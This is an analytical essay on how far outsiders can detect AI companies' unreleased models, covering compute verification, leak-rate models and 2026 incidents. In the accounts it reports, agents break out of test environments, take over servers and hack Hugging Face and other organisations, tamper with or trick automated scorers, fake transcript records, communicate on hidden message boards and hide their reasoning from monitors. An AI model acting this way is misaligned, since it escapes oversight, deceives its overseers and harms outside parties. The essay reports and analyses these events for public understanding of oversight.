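An electricity company in British Columbia has done this kind of search before. Cannabis growers there once stole electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 AI chips. The company compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

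Parshall leaves out projects that generate their own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more. So a government could probably power a very large project off the grid, though a private group would struggle to.

The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint slowdown by the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, 1.5% is about 300,000, or 15 times what Parshall's two-year training run requires. A hidden project of that size could train serious models.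 The estimate is reassuring because the group expects the project's research to be slow, but *Additional Research for Plan A* says the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

Inspectors who find a data centre still need to know what it is being used for. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter can detect the regular rhythm of training in a data centre whose operator claims only to run finished models. The best disguise escaped detection in about one case in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more computing power to train an equally good model.

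However, an internal model that writes code or plans experiments is also a finished model in use, so the meter would not distinguish it from a chatbot answering customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that if a violator uses its AI only internally, such as for AI research, the wider effects on society that might reveal the violation could come later.

Nuclear inspection gives some idea of how well a mature system can detect secret programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a detection probability of about 90%, in line with assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It counts four clandestine programmes uncovered since 1991, though the number that inspectors missed is unknown.

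| Estimate | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% (*Introducing Plan A*) | Share of existing chips that governments could locate | Cooperation between the United States and China |
| 95% (Parshall) | Chance of finding at least one site of a hidden network | In many scenarios, tens of thousands of inspections a year |
| About 86% (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) | Chance of noticing well-disguised training within a day | A meter at a known data centre |
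| About 90% (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*) | Chance of detecting covert nuclear weapons work | An international inspectorate |

None of these figures measures the chance that the public would learn of a secret model at OpenAI or Google. Those companies don't need to hide their computers, so exposure would depend mostly on whether people who work there disclosed it.

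### How long a group can keep a secret

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of this to test claims such as a faked Moon landing. Suppose *N* people know a secret and each has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes calls this φ and treats it as the rate of exposure per year. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

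**L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Grimes later corrected the formula for groups that grow or shrink, where the changing rate has to be added up over time (*Correction*, 2016). The formula for groups of constant size stays the same.

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. He assumed each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest *p*, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four exposures a year for every million people who know the secret. The FBI case gave a rate 60 times higher.

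AI companies leak far more than intelligence agencies do, so the table also shows a rate 1,000 times higher than Grimes's. At that rate, 5,000 people would produce about 20 leaks a year.

| People who know | Yearly leak rate per person | Exposed within 1 year | Exposed within 5 years | Within 1 year, without the formula's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.000409% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 0.000409% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
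| 50 | 0.409% | 17% | 60% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 0.409% | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The 63% limit is a fault in the formula. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the yearly risk cannot exceed 1 − 1/e, or 63%, however many people know the secret and however badly they keep it. The limit also depends on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks, which makes the limit 63% a week.

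If people leak independently, a better formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), which gives the last column. The two formulas differ most over short periods. With 5,000 people and the higher leak rate, Grimes's formula gives an 8% chance of exposure within a month, and this one gives 82%.

The leak rate is a bigger problem than the formula. The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. But Grimes counted everybody in each institution as knowing the secret, which has the opposite effect. If only 300 of the agency's 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, the leak rate would be about 100 times higher. Three cases are too few to tell which error is larger.

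Hagen also points out that people may not believe a leak, and that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. The second point is especially important for AI, because a company that wanted six months to let its models improve each other would not care much about a leak in year five.

### When most of the workers are AI

In this model, replacing human researchers with AI helps a company keep a project secret by lowering *N*, the number of people who know about it, even if those people are no more loyal. At the higher leak rate and without the formula's ceiling, going from 5,000 people to 50 cuts the chance of exposure within a year from over 99.9% to 19%. Over three months, the chance for 50 people is about 5%.

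A company with a secret frontier AI project would need to explain its missing staff and missing product. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests it could say that it was cutting its workforce to raise the average level of talent, as Elon Musk did at Twitter, or that its new model kept cheating on tasks and was not ready for release. Both explanations could be true of an ordinary company, so they would attract little attention. The company could also have finished most of its data centres before the secret period began.

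AI workers might also be less likely to object than human workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that an institution's leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves.

But 50 is probably too low for the number who know that something is going on. Researchers who lose their computing power will ask where it went, and finance staff see the bills. These people could reveal that a project exists without knowing how capable its model is, so *N* is smaller for the model's capabilities than for the project's existence, and the capabilities are much easier to keep secret. The AI workers could also expose the project, even if every human keeps quiet. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face affected another company, and an accident like that can reveal a model to outsiders.

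### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War is the best-known attempt to develop a powerful technology in secret. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes its laboratory at Los Alamos, a town that did not appear on maps, where families arrived under code names and scientists had cover stories. The whole project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak.

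Most members of Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing it. The Army put the money into general war budgets, and in 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few congressional leaders about the project so that they could help get the funding approved. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into war spending, had asked about the project's factories in 1943, but Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman got a full briefing only after he became President in April 1945.

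The press knew a little about the Manhattan Project. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and nearly all complied. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* nevertheless revealed the existence of a secret city in New Mexico run by Robert Oppenheimer, but its article contained only rumours about the project's purpose.

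Workers also talked. The project's official history records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards. That is several per thousand workers per year, close to the higher leak rate in the table. The American public still did not find out, because most workers knew only their own small part and newspapers did not print what they heard. Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret therefore did not hold here.

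Soviet intelligence knew far more than Congress did. In 1941 it learned of British work on an atomic bomb. The following year the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a weapon. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall then passed on design details from inside Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

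An AI company would find some of the Manhattan Project's secrecy harder to repeat. It has no wartime censor, its employees can resign and join a rival, and it wants publicity to attract investors and staff. But it doesn't need to build secret towns or recruit 130,000 people, because a small team can work in publicly known data centres. It could also use a secret model every day without anyone outside noticing, whereas using the bomb revealed the Army's project.

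Theft would matter more with AI than it did with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union still needed years to produce enough plutonium after it obtained the bomb's design. A spy who copies a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. A company could hide a model from its own country's voters and still have it stolen by a foreign government, which would be the worst combination for anyone hoping secrecy will allow more time for safety work.

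### Whether governments already have stronger models

Some people believe the US government already has secret AI models more powerful than those of AI companies. They have some historical grounds for this. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. Academics discovered it independently a few years later, and Britain did not reveal GCHQ's work until 1997.

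But that discovery took a few clever people and very little equipment. A frontier model takes very many chips from a handful of manufacturers, plus researchers who mostly work for a few well-known companies. If a government had hired enough of those researchers to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic, their colleagues would have noticed, much as Flyorov noticed the missing papers. Some of the million or so chips with no known owner could belong to a hidden government project, but the project would also have to use its chips better than companies that have more of them and years of practice.

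The government's behaviour also suggests that it has no secret model better than the companies' models. In June 2026 the White House set up its voluntary scheme for testing companies' models before release, which would be less urgent if officials already had a better one. This is weak evidence, since a government with a stronger model might still want to know what companies were about to sell.

It is much more likely that officials have early access to company models, or to versions that refuse fewer requests. They may also have adapted some models for classified work such as breaking into computers, and these could outperform any public model at that task. This would put the government ahead of the public, but not ahead of the companies in general ability.

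*USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy gave a median estimate of 34% that a project led by the US government would be the first to build AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. The question was about who would lead the project, which would not have to be secret.

Chinese companies and the state might cooperate to keep a model secret. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three ways China could handle a model as strong as Claude Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and everyone else hears only rumours. Satellites could still detect the data centres, and American intelligence might learn what the model could do, but the public in both countries would know only what officials chose to tell them.

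## What incidents and leaks have revealed about unreleased models

In 2026 the public learned about unreleased models three times in ways the companies had not planned. An OpenAI test went wrong and harmed another company, Anthropic left a draft announcement on an open server, and people who knew about both companies' internal models talked to a reporter. Each time, outsiders learned that a stronger model existed, but much less about what it could do or how dangerous it was.

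### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own, when some of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, and most of the activity came from a research model the company had never intended to release.

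OpenAI had already missed several warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal server, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert during the hacking test, and the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, but the leaders handling incidents did not realise that agents were using it to communicate, and testing resumed two days later.

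Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model was involved. It suggested a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one without any, and did not mention that the attack might have come from a leading AI company's own test. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the police, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that the FBI knew about it before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

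On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert went off, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the agents without OpenAI's help.

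| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees the message board and unauthorised internet access | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | Nothing |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents control an internal server and take it offline | Nothing until the next day, when OpenAI tells the software's maker about a flaw |
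| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | No change |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an attack and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | An unknown AI system was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face about its own data | No change |
| 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's systems and set off an alert | No change |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises its own models | Hugging Face learns who was responsible |
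| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unnamed model took part |
| 28 July | OpenAI updates its statement | The stronger model was a research prototype |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff speak at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had used message boards since May |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and so do METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI had missed earlier warnings |

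Eight weeks passed between the first sign and OpenAI's announcement. For nearly all of that time, OpenAI did not know about the break-in, so it was not hiding it. In June, different teams each knew a small part of what was going on, so a whistleblower would have had little to report. Once OpenAI recognised its models, it told the public within a day.

### What the accident revealed about the model

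The first public account was right that an unreleased model was involved but wrong or unclear about much else. OpenAI (2026) initially called it a "pre-release model", which suggested a coming release. A week later, it said the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. It also said at first that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The later investigation found that they could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

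Some press reports needed correcting too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents had hacked a second company, Modal Labs. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents had broken into an application run by one of Modal's customers, and Modal said its own platform was unharmed.

By the end of August, outsiders knew that the research model was about the same size as the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff had used it. Outsiders also learned of a second internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra. On 19 July, agents running on that model had used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of an internal server.

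None of this shows how far ahead OpenAI's internal models were. OpenAI published no general test scores for the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, with some of its safeguards off, and one Sol agent repeated a central step of the break-in after another agent had worked it out. The research model may have been more dangerous because of how OpenAI trained it, without being much more capable overall. Sabin (2026) adds in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models in training for exploiting their surroundings, which may have taught them to do it more.

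OpenAI stresses that the safeguards on its public products, which it says would have detected the attack, were not running. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that experts think the test environments had preventable weaknesses, and points out that the models were trying to complete their tests and had not gone "completely rogue". These points are some reassurance to OpenAI's customers, but not to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

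### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but worked there for six, over three visits. The formal scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The investigators took no payment.

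The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. It probably had, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

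The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. It worked out from these that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

To check whether records were missing, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The figures for that week are therefore fairly reliable, although many come from automated searches.

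The investigators are less sure of their account of why the agents acted as they did. Three people could not read so much material, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. At least 96 transcripts also contained records that agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, though better ones would have been harder to find. The agents' written reasoning suggests that the fakes were meant to fool the scorer, not people.

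OpenAI did not let the investigators run the research model, and said its own researchers no longer had access either. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the model. Wijk and colleagues say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions.

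The agreement left out the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards and its plans to fix them. It also left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions matter most to someone deciding whether OpenAI can safely use its next internal model.

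The two reports of 26 August therefore do little to corroborate each other. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their job did not include confirming its claims. Everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing facts, but no outsider has checked whether there were other warnings.

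### Complaints about the terms

The strongest criticism came from *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer. Jackson and Ford praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They also quoted Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. His colleague Cotra wrote that the world should not have to depend on companies volunteering to bring in investigators.

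On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought the method would fail catastrophically against a model seriously trying to deceive people. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its data proved inadequate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's own report did not include the exact instructions it had given the agents.

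The visits support both the critics and OpenAI. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they got 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and Greenblatt said this greatly changed their understanding of the event. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, even these respected investigators would have published a less accurate account. OpenAI chose to extend the investigation, but it was free to refuse.

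### What followed

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* describes how Anthropic responded to OpenAI's news by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July the company announced that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model had broken into three outside organisations, in incidents that went back to April. Meta then disclosed a similar problem, according to Sabin. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes further cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI models, which two outside testing organisations reported in early August.

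Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training. By late August OpenAI had shut down the research model and delayed Astra. On 1 September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some training. These pauses affected internal work, which customers and critics of public products can rarely influence.

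On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, staff at several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow AI development in case this became necessary. They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

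OpenAI supported the letter as a company, saying that the world will need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But on the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was full of doom, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

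The break-in probably helped the letter get attention, but it was not the only cause of the letter. Anthropic had called for a verifiable way to pause AI development in June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the agents. A week is also a short time to write a joint statement and collect more than a thousand signatures.

The letter gave the public no new facts about any unreleased model. Some signatories had worked with such models, so their worry is indirect evidence, but readers could not tell what they had seen. A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures from the first day. Nearly a quarter of them (267) are anonymous, even though some of the industry's most senior people had signed. Staff would presumably be even more cautious about describing a particular model.

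Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and Sabin reports that attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The European Commission reportedly plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, though lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers such tests.

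### The early exposure of Claude Mythos

The Mythos leak, which seems to have been accidental, came four months before the break-in became public. On 26 March, Fortune magazine revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026), the company's publishing software made files public unless someone changed a setting. Anthropic blamed human error.

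The files included a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in "cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). It also said that training was complete, that the model was expensive to run, and that Anthropic planned to give it first to organisations that defend against cyberattacks. The post had two versions with different names for the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), so Anthropic was apparently still choosing between them.

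The leak was unusually reliable. Two outside security researchers had reviewed the files, and Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model with a few customers. It called the model a "step change" and the most capable it had built. Anthropic's official test results in April also supported what the leaked draft said about hacking.

But Anthropic published those results so soon after the leak that outsiders got the news a few weeks early at most. The leak also gave them only the company's own description of its product, without the detailed results they needed to judge it.

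The files came from a system for preparing web pages, so they were likely to mention only models that Anthropic planned to announce. A research prototype like OpenAI's would probably never have appeared there. Leaks of this kind can reveal a future product early, but they are a poor way to learn about models a company intends to keep to itself.

### Anonymous sources in November

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic for a 24 November Axios report on unreleased models. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

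According to these sources, the models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several felt that their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied that it had much stronger models or that its staff were worried about them. Amodei gave a fuller public response six days later.

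The report has so many sources that it is good evidence of a serious dispute inside the companies. It is also a sign that AI companies leak readily, because Mills found more sources for one article than 5,000 people would produce in a year at the higher leak rate in the earlier calculation.

It is much weaker evidence about the models themselves. Readers can't tell how many employees "many" means, which models each source had used, or whether several people were repeating the same story. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Mills gave no test results that an outsider could check, and the only researcher quoted on deception was describing what would happen if companies made models much smarter, not what a current model had done.

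The evidence that outsiders can check is mixed. METR's figures gave Anthropic's best internal model a seven-week lead, which seems too small to fit the sources' account. But the break-in had already shown that an internal model could escape a test environment and that the company might not notice. Readers of the Axios report have good reason to ask for an independent inspection, but not enough information to predict what it would find.

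### Whether the public can rely on incidents

The public learns things from an accident that it could not easily learn otherwise. OpenAI had no commercial reason to announce a prototype it would never sell, but the break-in forced it to. The news also came early enough to affect Astra. This is an exception to the argument's fifth premise, that no other channel makes up for the public's inability to see internal models.

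The public found out only after the agents had reached another company's systems, somebody had noticed, investigators had connected the attack to the right model, and someone had disclosed it. The server takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July had no significant outside victim, and it became public only because of the break-in a week later. In May, agents had already used other people's credentials to create files on Hugging Face's site, and the public did not hear about this for months.

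Incidents may go undisclosed even when they have outside victims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Anthropic's three break-ins as undetected until the company's review, so at least one had gone unnoticed for about three months or more. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement. It found about one for every 47,000 test runs, so a company that checked a small sample could easily have missed all three.

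Some dangerous models may never cause a visible accident. A model that did as it was told could help its company build much stronger successors, or help a few executives gain power, without breaking into anything. A model that was better at hiding its actions might leave less evidence. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get.

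Better security would also mean that the public learns less from incidents. OpenAI says it is isolating its test environments more strictly and monitoring agents more closely. If these measures work, the next model that behaves as the research model did will harm nobody outside OpenAI, and the public will probably hear about it only if OpenAI chooses to report it or the law requires it to.

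## What companies publish about models they have not released

AI companies voluntarily publish a good deal about their internal models, and laws in California and New York now require some reporting. These documents give outsiders a fair idea of what the companies use the models for, but a poorer idea of how dangerous the models are, because the companies run most of the tests and decide which results to publish.

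### System cards and risk reports

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. The card discusses how far the model could help someone make a weapon, break into computers or speed up AI research.

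Staff may use a model for weeks before its system card comes out. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this happened with Mythos Preview. Some cards come out after the model is made available. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter document of the same kind, about three weeks later. A company may not publish a card at all for a model it only uses internally.

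Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover its models as of a certain date, whether or not it has released them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in the first, a pilot, that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. That assessment covered use by Anthropic's staff as well as by customers. Anthropic published a company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) in February and a second edition, also called *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The August edition has sections on unreleased models, the review a model goes through before internal use, and how Anthropic monitors that use.

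The six months between reports is long enough, at the recent pace, for the length of tasks that AI can handle to triple. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, so it missed the two stronger models that METR disclosed in November.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It said it was still working towards this. Such documents would exist before anyone used the model, but the public would benefit only if the company published them.

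### Model 2, Astra and AlphaEvolve

In its August report, Anthropic described Model 2, a model it had no plans to release. Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

*Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (新智元, 2026) reports some of the scores. On CoBench, a test of real research tasks at Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8%, about 8 points more than Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's human researchers scored 85%. On AECI, the combined index that METR later used, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which fits the lead of about three weeks that dprkay read from METR's graph. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude wrote the great majority of the code going into its products and systems, and that AI had sped up its research considerably but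 had not yet doubled its pace. A doubling is one of the conditions that trigger the AI research threshold in the company's safety policy.

The report does not make clear how many other models there were. Anthropic told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found only one other unreleased model in the document, Model 1, which was broadly similar to Mythos 5 and which Anthropic did not expect to use widely.

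The disclosure was also misreported. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributed the decision not to release Model 2 to safety concerns, but Anthropic had told Axios that the decision was part of its standard research process.

The report's most embarrassing disclosures were two safeguard failures that had little to do with Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic also reported a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without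 monitoring or restrictions. Ordinary customers could not have discovered either problem by using Claude.

OpenAI disclosed the most dangerous known ability of its model Astra before general release. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Two weeks later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

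OpenAI also reported how its use of computing power changed after it restricted Astra internally. On 7 August it required staff to run the model only in more secure environments. The following week, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models used 59% less computing power, but increased use on other models made up about 85% of the drop. This suggests that a rule limiting one internal model may mostly move the work to others.

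OpenAI has been vaguer about models it was not preparing to sell, such as the Hugging Face prototype and the model behind its October mathematics work.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and improve algorithms. By then, one of AlphaEvolve's improvements had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year, saving on average 0.7% of the company's computing power. Another had cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%. Google had therefore been using AlphaEvolve, on a small scale, to help build later Gemini models before the public had heard of the system.

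| | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, August–November 2026 | Google DeepMind, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Model 1 and Model 2, both code names | Astra, but only descriptions of the research prototype and the mathematics model | AlphaEvolve |
| Abilities | Test scores, one set beside those of human staff | Astra's hacking ability, and the mathematics model's proofs | Examples of better algorithms |
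| Internal uses | Coding, agentic work and producing data | Research tasks, with success rates and the value of AI used | Data centres, chip design and training Gemini |
| Safeguards | Review before internal use, and monitoring | Isolated test environments, monitoring and extra limits on Astra | Checks that the code worked |
| Incidents | Hacking during tests, and missing filters | The Hugging Face break-in, and agents that weakened monitoring | None mentioned |

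AlphaEvolve was built around existing models and came before most of the current reporting practices, so the table can't rank the three companies' openness today. It does show that internal uses are the easiest thing to learn about, because companies like to describe how productive their AI has made them. By contrast, OpenAI published its posts on safeguards mostly after a break-in that it had already had to explain.

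### How OpenAI measures its own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI has published such evidence in two posts, both titled *Research acceleration*, the first on 6 September 2026 and the second on 18 November.

For the September post, OpenAI sorted the tasks its researchers gave to AI agents by how long it estimated a person would need. An AI classifier then judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It changed the method for November and recalculated the March figures to make the two months comparable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October results.

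| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours completed without help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours completed without help | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Value of AI used per day by the median researcher | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Value of AI used per day at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

The success rates doubled or more in seven months, but the agents may not have improved that much. OpenAI itself warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The effect could be large, because success varies so much by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, and at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and *w* was the share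 that involved monitoring, the overall success rate would be

**S = 0.79*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*)**

If *w* rose from 10% to 40%, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents did not improve. These shares are invented, and researchers delegate many other kinds of work. An outsider would need the real shares for both months to know how much of the reported rise came from better AI.

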